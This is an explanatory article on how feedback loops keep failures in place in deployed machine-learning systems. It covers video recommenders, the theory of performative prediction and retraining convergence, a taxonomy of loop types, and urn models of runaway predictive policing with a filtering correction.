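# How feedback loops keep failures in place in deployed AI systems

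## Deployed AI systems, feedback and failures that persist

Deployment is the stage at which an AI system leaves development and people begin to use it or act on its outputs. Those outputs can then affect the records that engineers use to train the next version. For example, if a bank uses a credit model to screen applicants, the people it rejects leave no repayment record. If a video site uses a model to fill its home page, its viewing records mostly cover the videos it showed people there. A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's outputs affect its own later inputs, training or use.

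Feedback loops often improve a system, as when a spam filter gets better because users mark the messages it missed. But a loop can also keep a fault in place if the fault helps produce the evidence people use to judge the system. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a research project's web page, warns that some self-reinforcing loops spiral into "harmful, hard-to-reverse states". The claim that these states are hard to reverse needs separate evidence.

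The idea is older than machine learning. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a solvent bank that fails because a false rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice, and one of his cases was American trade unions that excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded men had little other work open to them and crossed picket lines, which seemed to confirm the unions' view. Merton also reported that this pattern could be reversed, since Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

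Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, added the condition that the outcome would have been different if the believer had believed something else. He also required that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a response to facts that it helped to create. An engineer who treats a recommender's click data as plain evidence of users' taste makes the same mistake.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave an early account of feedback loops in machine-learning engineering. It separated direct loops, in which a model influences the choice of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, improving either changes what users click on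 in both. The engineers held that loops are harder to detect and address when they work gradually, as can happen when a team rarely updates its model. They based this on experience and gave no measurements for it.

### One turn of a video recommender

A video recommender illustrates the whole cycle, which begins when the model predicts a score for each viewer and candidate video. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write this score as *s(u, i, c)*, the expected value of recommending item *i* to user *u* in context *c*, such as the time of day or the device. In a classic version, the model holds one list of numbers for each user and another for each video. The score is the inner product of the two lists, *s(u, i) = p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>*, which is large when the viewer's tastes match the video's traits. A fault can enter at this step. For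 example, if past records contain few views of beekeeping videos, the model may score them too low for a viewer who would have enjoyed them.

The site then sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list, so a video can lose most of its visibility because of a small error in its score. The viewer clicks, watches for a while, or scrolls past. The layout also distorts these responses, because people pay more attention to whatever is at the top, relevant or not.

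YouTube says it logs over 80 billion signals a day about how users respond, including clicks, watch time, survey responses and likes. But users can't click on videos the site never showed them, so a missing click may mean that a user disliked a video or only that it was never on the screen. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias, and *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options (2025)* describes how it pushes later generations of a model towards items similar to those of the past. *WatchLens* (Kim, 2026) introduces a research platform that helps diagnose the problem by recording the recommendation policy and ranking position with every viewing event, so that analysts can see the conditions under which a click arose.

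Someone then has to choose how to measure success. Few sites can observe enjoyment directly, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for the goal people care about. This choice introduces a fault whenever the metric doesn't match the goal. Clicks are the simplest proxy, but a poor one. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared recommending videos by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had flipped past it. The company switched to watch time. According to its help page, the system now aims for long-term viewer satisfaction, using signals such as watch duration, dismissals and survey answers.

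Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. This repeats the beekeeping error because the site did not show the viewer the beekeeping videos, so the viewer did not click on them, and nothing in the new data contradicts the old low score.

Finally, companies decide whether to launch the new version, usually by running an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the measured results. *NEXT (2026)*, a paper on a short-video recommender, gives a good reason to test on live users: a model can do well on the usual offline metrics by replaying past engagement, and it scores worse for sensible suggestions that are new to the viewer. The paper's live test ran for several weeks on a platform of about 100 million users and found a 0.53% increase in watch time.

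But an A/B test can also reintroduce a fault. If the launch metric misses the same problem as the training data, the faulty version wins. *MTRec (2025)* corrected a recommender trained on clicks, because a click need not mean satisfaction, and reported that the correction raised average viewing time by about 7%, though viewing time is also a proxy for satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation (2026)* compared questionnaire answers as well as stay time, likes and follows, but its test lasted seven days, too short to catch a change in taste that builds over months.

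In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Google engineers Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop and a way to correct it. Users tend to rate familiar items higher, so a model trained on their ratings predicts higher scores for familiar items, and the site recommends more of them. The correction divides each video's predicted rating by the average predicted rating of videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. For example, a video from a favourite channel with a predicted rating of 4.4, where the average for such channels is 4.0, would get an adjusted score of 1.10. A video from an unknown channel with a predicted rating of 3.6, where the average is 3.0, would get 1.20 and rank higher. YouTube launched the correction after A/B tests in which, according to the team, viewers spent a larger share of their time on novel videos while total watch time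 held steady. The size of the effect is uncertain because none of the four confidence intervals reported for the method contains its corresponding estimate.

### Direction, pressure and incentives

The familiarity loop is a reinforcing loop, which enlarges a deviation. A little extra exposure for familiar videos leads to more exposure. A balancing loop shrinks a deviation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example. A service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the difference in traffic between that road and the others narrows. Either kind of loop can have good or bad effects. A reinforcing loop can bring an excellent video a larger audience, and the balancing loop in the traffic example makes the forecast wrong.

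The strength of a feedback loop depends in part on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high score on a metric. An editor who tries two thumbnail images and keeps the one with more clicks applies a little pressure. A programme that generates ten thousand thumbnails and keeps the best applies much more, and is far more likely to find an image that draws clicks for a reason unrelated to the video. The metric then becomes a less reliable measure, an effect usually called Goodhart's law. The pressure can come from training, testing or managers with a quarterly target.

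In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, the metric is a reward signal, the score the model is trained to raise. For a recommender, it might be the minutes a viewer watches after each suggestion. De Pasquale and colleagues regard reinforcement learning for recommenders as promising but still largely experimental, so on most video sites, metrics influence recommendations through ordinary prediction and ranking.

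People also respond to metrics when they have an incentive to. Creators on a video site want viewers, and the ranking determines who gets them. In its post on the move to watch time, YouTube said that some creators had shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. The company told both groups that the tactic might not work. Even so, the altered videos became part of the stock from which the recommender chose.

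### Errors that end, errors that recur, errors that feed themselves

An isolated error is a wrong output that does not make the same error more likely later. For example, a site offers a horror film to a viewer who hates horror, and she dismisses it. Her dismissal either has no further effect or improves the next prediction.

A repeated error is a series of errors with a single lasting cause. If a bug in the date code hides every video uploaded on 29 February, the error will recur for as long as the bug remains, but hiding the videos does not help keep the bug in place. Repeated errors can still be ruinous without feedback. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code had started running again.

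A stabilised failure is a failure whose own effects help to keep it in place. The low score of the beekeeping videos is an example, since it prevents the views that would have raised it. A version of Biggs's counterfactual can distinguish a stabilised failure from a repeated error. The test is to cut the path by which the output returns, for instance by showing some videos at random and training on the responses, and see whether the failure fades. The beekeeping error should fade, but the date bug will not, whatever the site does with its training data. Real failures can mix the two, because a loop may maintain a fault after an engineer has removed the bug that started it.

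This definition depends on why a failure persists, regardless of how hard it is to correct. A repeated error can go unnoticed for years in old code, and a stabilised failure can be corrected by something as small as the division in the familiarity correction. If difficulty were part of the definition, stabilised failures would be harder to correct by definition, and nobody could test that claim.

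### Five places where a decision can return

The term "feedback loop" covers many different processes, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, mainly from the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, sorted loops by the part of the decision process they alter. In their scheme, a person enters the system from some population, with real characteristics that are available to the system only through measured features. A model turns the features into a prediction, the prediction leads to a decision, and the later outcome can serve as training data. The decision can affect any of these parts except the act of prediction itself.

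| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its new data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A borrower repays a loan and her credit score rises |
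| ML model | The data set for training or testing | An employer learns about the skills only of the candidates it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate, set because of a predicted default, makes default more likely |

The group checked the scheme against 27 papers and claims only that it covers the cases in that literature. Several loops can run at once, and lending can show all five. Some have an adversarial form, in which people react strategically to the decision rule, though not necessarily with malice. For example, a student might study harder to meet a college's published criteria, which changes her real preparation, or only drill for the entrance test, which changes her measured features.

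Recommenders are prone to the loop through the model's data, because only the items that a site recommends receive feedback. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that this skewed feedback can also end up in the test set and make the model that produced it look better than it is. They cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested offline without considering model updates. Their own search of 347 records found only 24 studies that had tested a correction over repeated rounds or on live users.

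Pagan and colleagues demonstrated with a simulated recommender that a feedback loop's effect on an error depends on the type of loop. The simulation had 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. The model predicted each user's interest from past clicks. The site showed the item if the prediction exceeded 0.5, then refitted the model on the results.

In the sampling run, users who got no recommendation left, and new users joined each group in proportion to its current size. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 within 10,000 steps and stayed there. The individual loop polarised users' interests, as expected given the assumption that each recommendation strengthens an interest and each omission weakens it.

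Two of the loops removed errors. The feature run began by understating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks had corrected the bias after 50,000 steps. In the run where the site learned only from users it had shown the item to, predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group. Predictions for the other group stayed poor for much longer, but they also recovered because noise occasionally led the site to recommend the item to users from that group, which provided the missing data.

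The outcome loop had the opposite effect, introducing bias into a model that started without any. Each recommendation made a click 20% more likely and each omission made one 20% less likely, so the retrained model came to predict clicks correctly but underlying interests incorrectly. Its error settled at about +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other.

All of these figures follow from the rules the group wrote into the simulation, so they don't show how common each result is in practice. They do show that feedback doesn't always make an error worse. They also show why Pagan and colleagues focus more on where the whole system settles than on whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing. Saturation can stop a reinforcing loop from growing, and a balancing loop can oscillate. The outcome run settled on a model that fitted its own data well but its users badly. This is the risk with a performatively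 stable model, meaning one that best fits the data its own deployment produces.

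## When retraining settles on a wrong answer

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. If the model caused the change, the new version will change the data again, and the cycle may never end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern recognized this problem in 1928. He argued that nobody could forecast an economy with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change the activity it predicted.

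In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that a forecast can come true even after people read it and react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's predicted vote share, and a slightly different forecast would never make the result jump. If the result is plotted against the forecast, both from 0 to 1, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the result equals the forecast. This is a fixed point, a state that the next round of the process leaves unchanged.

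In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt took up the idea in machine learning. They asked when retraining reaches a fixed point and whether the model at that point is any good.

### Stable models and optimal models

The paper's main tool is the distribution map, *D(θ)*. Here *θ* stands for a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and *D(θ)* is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The distribution can therefore differ from model to model, whereas ordinary machine-learning theory assumes a single distribution for all models.

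Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation. A company deploys the current model, collects the data that result, and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. The loss *ℓ(z; θ)* measures how badly the model does on a data point *z*. In symbols, with E for the average and "arg min" for the value of *θ* that makes the average smallest:

*θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)*

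A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, *PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)*, which is its expected loss on the data it produces. To check for stability, we compare all candidate models on the data produced by the current model, whereas to check for optimality, we evaluate each candidate on the data it would produce if deployed.

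A biased coin shows how the stable model can differ from the one with the lowest performative risk. In the paper's example, a feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is *½ + μX + εθX*. Here *μ* is the coin's bias without any effect from the prediction, and *ε* is the strength of that effect. The model predicts a chance of heads of *½ + θX*, and its loss is the squared error. When a model with parameter *θ* is in use, the data have a bias of *μ + εθ*, so retraining sets the next parameter to that value. The stable model satisfies *θ = μ + εθ*, so its parameter is *θ = μ/(1 − ε)*. The performative risk is *¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²*, which is lowest at *θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)*.

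With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.3, retraining from 0 gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and soon settles at about 0.143. When *X* is +1, this stable model predicts heads with a probability of 0.643, and heads comes up exactly that often. Its risk is about 0.230. The optimal parameter, 0.25, gives a model that predicts heads with a probability of 0.75 when *X* is +1. Heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time, yet the risk is lower, at 0.225, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If engineers retrained this model once, the parameter would drop to 0.175 and the model would lose part of its advantage.

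A company can lower its model's risk by learning what its customers like, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Because of steering, an optimal model may be worse for the people whose behaviour it predicts. A wrong prediction can also be good for the people it concerns. In the running example of *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), some American school districts predict which students may fail to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate and the prediction turns out wrong, as the district wanted.

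A company can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether the new one does better on that data. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because the company would need to know how every other model would perform after deployment, and current data don't contain that information. So the company can retrain, find no improvement, and correctly conclude that its model fits the evidence best, even though a model it has never tried would perform much better once deployed.

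### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions. The loss must be *γ*-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning its graph is a bowl with a curvature of at least *γ*. It must also be *β*-smooth, meaning that moving a data point changes the slope of the bowl by at most *β* times the distance moved. The distribution map must be *ε*-sensitive, meaning that a change in the parameters shifts the data by at most *ε* times the size of that change. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

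Given these, retraining converges to a single stable model whenever *ε < γ/β*, that is, whenever the model's influence on the data is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. A change of size 1 in the model shifts the data by at most *ε*. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβ*, which moves the minimum by at most *ρ = εβ/γ*. The condition makes *ρ* less than 1, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.5 the distance at least halves each round, but at *ρ* = 0.99 halving can take 69 rounds.

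The paper also proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, and that this distance is small when the model's influence is weak and the loss changes slowly with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, built an example in which this bound is too loose to be useful. In one dimension, every data point is at *z = εθ*, and the loss is *−βθz + (γ/2)θ²*. With *β* and *γ* equal to 1 and *ε* equal to 0.8, retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.8 each round, so the model converges to 0, the only stable point, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is *−0.3θ²*, which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available.

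This happens in the example whenever *ε* lies between *γ/(2β)* and *γ/β*, the upper half of the range in which retraining is sure to converge. Miller and colleagues designed the example to prove that this outcome is possible, and it doesn't show how often the outcome occurs in real systems. They advise anticipating how the data will respond to a new model, because retraining alone leads only to stability.

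When a model's predictions influence outcomes more strongly or abruptly, retraining may never settle. In another example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces a 1, retraining moves the prediction to 1, the outcome becomes 0, and the cycle repeats. Institutions create jumps like this when they act at a cutoff. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, two patients with almost identical scores can have very different outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions that limit a model's influence "patently false in practice".

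*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once *ρ* rises even slightly above 1, finding even one stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for either problem. Finding a stable model remains this hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly.

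### Hardt's stable signal

The results so far treat a model's influence as something that must stay small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful account that allows the influence to be large. His starting point is that some part of the outcome usually doesn't depend on the model. Take a site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. He writes the average watch time of video *X*, with the current model *f<sub>t</sub>* in use, as

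*α f∗(X) + β f<sub>t</sub>(X)*

The function *f∗* is the stable signal, for instance the quality of the video, and *α* is its strength, which must be above zero. The second term is the feedback. The site gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, so people watch them for longer, and *β* measures how much. (Hardt's *β* has nothing to do with the smoothness constant in the convergence theorem.)

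The next model minimises the squared error plus a penalty, *δ* times the square of the prediction, where engineers choose *δ*. Because Hardt lets the model make a separate prediction for every video, the calculation is simple. If a video's average watch time under the current model is *m*, the best new prediction *a* minimises *(a − m)² + δa²*, and so *a = m/(1 + δ)*. Substituting the expression for *m* gives the rule for each round:

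*f<sub>t+1</sub> = [α f∗ + β f<sub>t</sub>] / (1 + δ)*

At the fixed point the old and new models are the same, so *f = α f∗/(1 + δ − β)*. Subtracting this from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by *β/(1 + δ)*, so after *t* rounds the error is *[β/(1 + δ)]<sup>t</sup>* times its starting value. Retraining therefore converges from any starting point as long as *β* lies between *−(1 + δ)* and *1 + δ*. This holds however weak the stable signal is, provided it isn't zero.

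A penalty on large predictions is a form of regularisation, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. In Hardt's model it weakens the feedback. Suppose *β* is 3. Without a penalty, each round roughly triples the predictions and they grow without limit. With *δ* = 6, the predictions settle at *α f∗/4*, and each round reduces their distance from that value to three sevenths of what it was. The settled predictions are no longer watch times in minutes. But every video's prediction shrinks by the same factor, so the videos are still ranked correctly, which is mostly what a recommender needs.

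Stability alone would be a poor way to judge a loop this strong. With *α* = 0.2, *β* = 1.5 and no penalty, the rule still mathematically has a fixed point, at *−0.4 f∗*, but a site that used that fixed point to rank its videos would put the best ones last.

Hardt also analyses a second method, normalisation, in which engineers rescale each new model to a fixed size before deploying it. Normalisation recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive *β*, from every starting point except the exact opposite of the signal. He applies similar algebra to language models that train partly on generated text.

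Hardt concludes that repeated training will eventually settle on quality, even if a click depends 90% on where the site displayed an item and only 10% on the item's quality. This runs against a common worry that display position will outweigh quality in recommenders. But the process can be slow. With *β* = 0.9 and no penalty, it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of a starting error, which is about three weeks for a team that retrains every day and five and a half years for one that retrains every quarter.

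### A bad start and a lasting bias

Suppose a single video has *f∗* = 1, *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0. The fixed point is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, which is the right answer. If the first model badly overrates the video and predicts 2, retraining shrinks the error without anyone having to notice it. The next prediction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, the one after is 1.64, and after ten rounds the prediction has fallen to about 1.11.

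Now suppose that the fault lies in the measurement. The site's logs might count time when a video is playing in a background tab, which adds 0.05 to the recorded watch time in every round. This extra term and the figures that follow extend Hardt's model and do not come from his paper. The rule becomes

*f<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.2 + 0.8 f<sub>t</sub> + 0.05*

and the fixed point moves to 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The logs are wrong by 0.05 but the prediction is wrong by 0.25, because each round adds a new error of 0.05 to four fifths of the old one. In general, with no penalty and *β* between 0 and 1, retraining multiplies a lasting bias by *1/(1 − β)*. At *β* = 0.9 the multiplier is 10.

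The obvious options for engineers who notice the inflated prediction are to reset the model to 1 or to repair the logs and leave the model unchanged.

| Rounds of retraining | Model starts at 2, logs correct | Model reset to 1, logs still biased | Logs repaired, model left at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
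| 20 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The reset appears to fix the failure completely on the first day, but the prediction climbs back to about 1.17 in five rounds and 1.22 in ten. Repairing the logs appears less effective at first, but the improvement lasts. In this simple model the failure has no hysteresis, meaning that once its cause is removed, any remaining error fades at the usual rate.

An audit could easily miss most of the error. When the prediction is 1.25, visitors watch for 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.20, because the site gives the video more prominence than it deserves. An auditor who compared the prediction with a perfect record of watch time would find a gap of only 0.05. The other 0.20 would not show up, because the inflated prediction raised watch time by that amount, much as the rumour in Merton's story made the bank insolvent.

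Hardt's shortcut would not detect the bias either. He shows that three consecutive models are enough to calculate *β* and the stable point without further retraining. In the run that starts at 2, the first two changes are −0.20 and −0.16, so *β* is their ratio, 0.8. The stable component is 1.8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2, and dividing it by 1 − *β* gives the right answer of 1 after two rounds of retraining. After the reset with biased logs, the models are 1, 1.05 and 1.09. The ratio is again 0.8, but the stable component is now 0.25, so the shortcut gives 1.25 instead of 1.

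Retraining cannot separate the quality of the video from the error in the logs, because neither depends on the model. A signal can stay stable while the model changes and still be wrong. Regularisation doesn't help, because the penalty shrinks the quality signal and the error by the same factor.

If the logs overstate every video's quality by the same amount, the ranking is still right. A bias that affects only some videos is more harmful because it can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a video with a quality of 0.9 often plays in background tabs and one with a quality of 1 never does. With the same numbers as before, the estimate for the weaker video settles at (0.18 + 0.05)/0.2 = 1.15 and the estimate for the better one at 1, so the site will keep ranking the weaker video higher however often it retrains.

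### Assumptions behind the hopeful result

Hardt's theorem improves on the earlier theory by showing that strong feedback doesn't have to produce a runaway loop. How far it applies to a particular product depends on several conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

One condition is that the site must keep showing every video at least occasionally, even if a new model makes some much rarer and others much more common. The site never showed the beekeeping videos, so retraining can't correct their low score, however good they are. Similarly, police who record crime mainly in the districts where a model sends them collect little data on other districts.

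The result about direction also assumes that feedback acts equally on every item. Hardt shows that it no longer holds when the feedback strength, *β*, differs between videos. Suppose one video has a stable component (*α f∗*) of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while a worse one has a stable component of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.8, perhaps because its thumbnail does well at the top of a page. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula gives 0.6 for the better video and 1.0 for the worse one. A penalty of *δ* = 4 restores the right order, with 0.067 for the better video and 0.048 for the worse. A heavy penalty can therefore help here too, although the team would have to know that it needed one.

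The basic model also assumes a linear response to predictions, though Hardt extends the proof to some nonlinear responses if the loss function matches the response curve. It assumes enough data to measure every average exactly. With one sample per update and a fixed step size, he guarantees only that the model ends up near the fixed point.

Finally, the outside world may change. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting model still fades if the signal and the feedback drift over time, as long as the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty. But the model may then have no single point to settle on, and his three-model shortcut stops working. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue that convergence to a fixed model can no longer be the goal when data respond partly to the model and partly to outside events. Outside changes also make diagnosis harder for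 a company, since a change in its logs could come from its own recommender or from a new school term.

### Convergence without limits on influence

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study online algorithms, which update a model as each new observation arrives. They remove the limits on influence altogether by requiring a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to converge. An institution with a mixture picks one of its models at random each time it makes a prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

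Farina and Perdomo proved that an equal mixture of all the models produced by any no-regret algorithm approaches stability as the number of rounds grows. Regret is the total loss of the models an algorithm used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks towards zero. They did not need to assume anything about how people respond to the predictions. The result also holds for several companies whose models affect each other's data and, with a looser kind of stability, when data depend on every model deployed in the past.

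Suppose that, in the example with the endless jumps between 0 and 1, engineers train on all the data gathered so far and not just the latest batch. Starting from 0, the predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and they approach 1/2. This is also the optimal prediction for this problem, so the mixture ends up both stable and optimal.

Pooling old data, however, slows the correction. In the example of the overrated video, the prediction of a model trained only on the latest batch fell from 2 to about 1.11 in ten rounds. If the team pools equal amounts of data from every round, the prediction is still about 1.54 after ten rounds, because the records from the first, faulty model stay in the training set. Similarly, a team with biased logs could repair the measurement and still have years of old records with the error in them.

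The number of deployments is another practical problem. Farina and Perdomo note in their paper on minimal deployments that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of models the earlier method needs grows as a power of *1/ε*, where *ε* is now the permitted distance from stability. Their new algorithm needs roughly *d log(1/ε)* models, where *d* is the number of parameters. That is far fewer when the team wants high accuracy, but still a lot if the model has millions of parameters. If the older conditions hold and *ρ* is at most 1, the team can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get one stable model.

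Both papers are about reaching stability, but Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that a stable solution can still have the highest performative risk of any solution. They leave open when stable and optimal solutions coincide. A better algorithm also does not correct a faulty measurement. Retraining on pooled data would still take the video with biased logs to 1.25, only more slowly.

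## Systems that choose the data they learn from

Hardt's hopeful result holds only if a site keeps showing every video at least occasionally. Many deployed systems don't meet that condition, because their decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The outcome a model learns to predict is called a label, and researchers call the records these systems produce selective labels.

Predictive policing software, for example, uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and police managers send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. The records include both incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. The discovered incidents depend directly on where managers sent the officers, and therefore on the software's earlier forecasts.

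### Drawing balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A, and black balls for those in area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

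Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the two areas have the same crime rate. The first draw is equally likely to pick either area. If it sends the officer to A and she finds a crime, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing A rises to 2/3. Another discovery in A raises it to 3/4. After two discoveries, the chance that both were in A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. After any number of discoveries, every split between the areas is equally likely.

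The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols, even though crime is the same in both. The department never finds out, because its model counts discoveries without dividing them by the number of visits.

If the urn starts with *n<sub>r</sub>* red balls and *n<sub>b</sub>* black ones, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to *x<sup>n<sub>r</sub>−1</sup>(1 − x)<sup>n<sub>b</sub>−1</sup>*. The more balls the urn starts with, the closer the long-run share tends to be to the starting share. For example, with 609 old records from one area and 379 from the other, the first area's share would settle close to 62%, even if the two areas had identical crime rates from then on.

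The limit is more extreme when the crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. Their goal is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime, which would be about 52% for B.

The proof covers only the limit, which the urn can take a very long time to approach. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and always gains the average number of balls, B needs about 79 years of daily patrols to reach two thirds of the visits, and hundreds of millions of years to reach nine tenths. With a gap this small, luck and old records affect B's share of visits far more over any realistic period than the slow drift towards B does.

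The urn shifts patrols to one area faster when the gap in incidents between areas is wider and when older data is dropped. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated drug use in Oakland, California, setting the daily number of incidents at 3.69 in the area with the most police records and 2.82 in the area with the second most. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that relies on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although its fair share based on incidents was 56.7%. The group found similar results without the disappearing balls.

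### Reported crime and the filter

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so reported incidents give the model information about areas it has neglected. Let *w* be the weight on reported incidents and 1 − *w* the weight on discovered ones, and suppose that residents report crimes at the true rates of 10% and 11%. If a share *x* of the patrols goes to B, the average number of balls added each day is

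*0.11 [w + (1 − w)x]* for B and *0.10 [w + (1 − w)(1 − x)]* for A.

The urn settles where B's share of the new balls equals *x*. Solving for *x* gives these long-run shares:

| Weight on reported crime | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

The last row is the fair share. As Ensign and colleagues stress, reported crime cannot remove the distortion entirely, but in this example an equal mix of the two sources leaves an error of just over one percentage point. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. For the two busiest Oakland areas in their study, the same calculation with equal weights gives the first area about 60% of patrols, while its fair share is 56.7%.

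The correction removes the remaining distortion by filtering the discovered incidents. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new ball only if the two differ in colour. Suppose 90% of patrols currently go to A. The chance of adding a ball for A is then 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and the chance of adding one for B is 0.1 × 0.9 times B's crime rate. Because the patrol rates contribute the same factor to both chances, the urn settles on the ratio of the true crime rates.

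With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the filter throws away 82% of the discovered incidents. A department could instead keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often officers visit the area, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. Both methods work only if officers visit every area at least occasionally, which is one reason for the deliberate exploration discussed later.

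Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its predicted rate for area *r* at time *t* is

*λ<sub>r</sub>(t) = μ<sub>r</sub> + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(t − t<sub>i</sub>)</sup>*

where *μ<sub>r</sub>* is a background rate and the sum runs over the recorded crimes in the area at earlier times *t<sub>i</sub>*. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on *θ* and fades at a speed set by *ω*. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the ordinary inputs led to patrol shares that varied wildly from run to run. With filtered inputs, the shares fluctuated around the correct ones. The filter works on the data before they enter the software, so a police force would not need access to the vendor's code.

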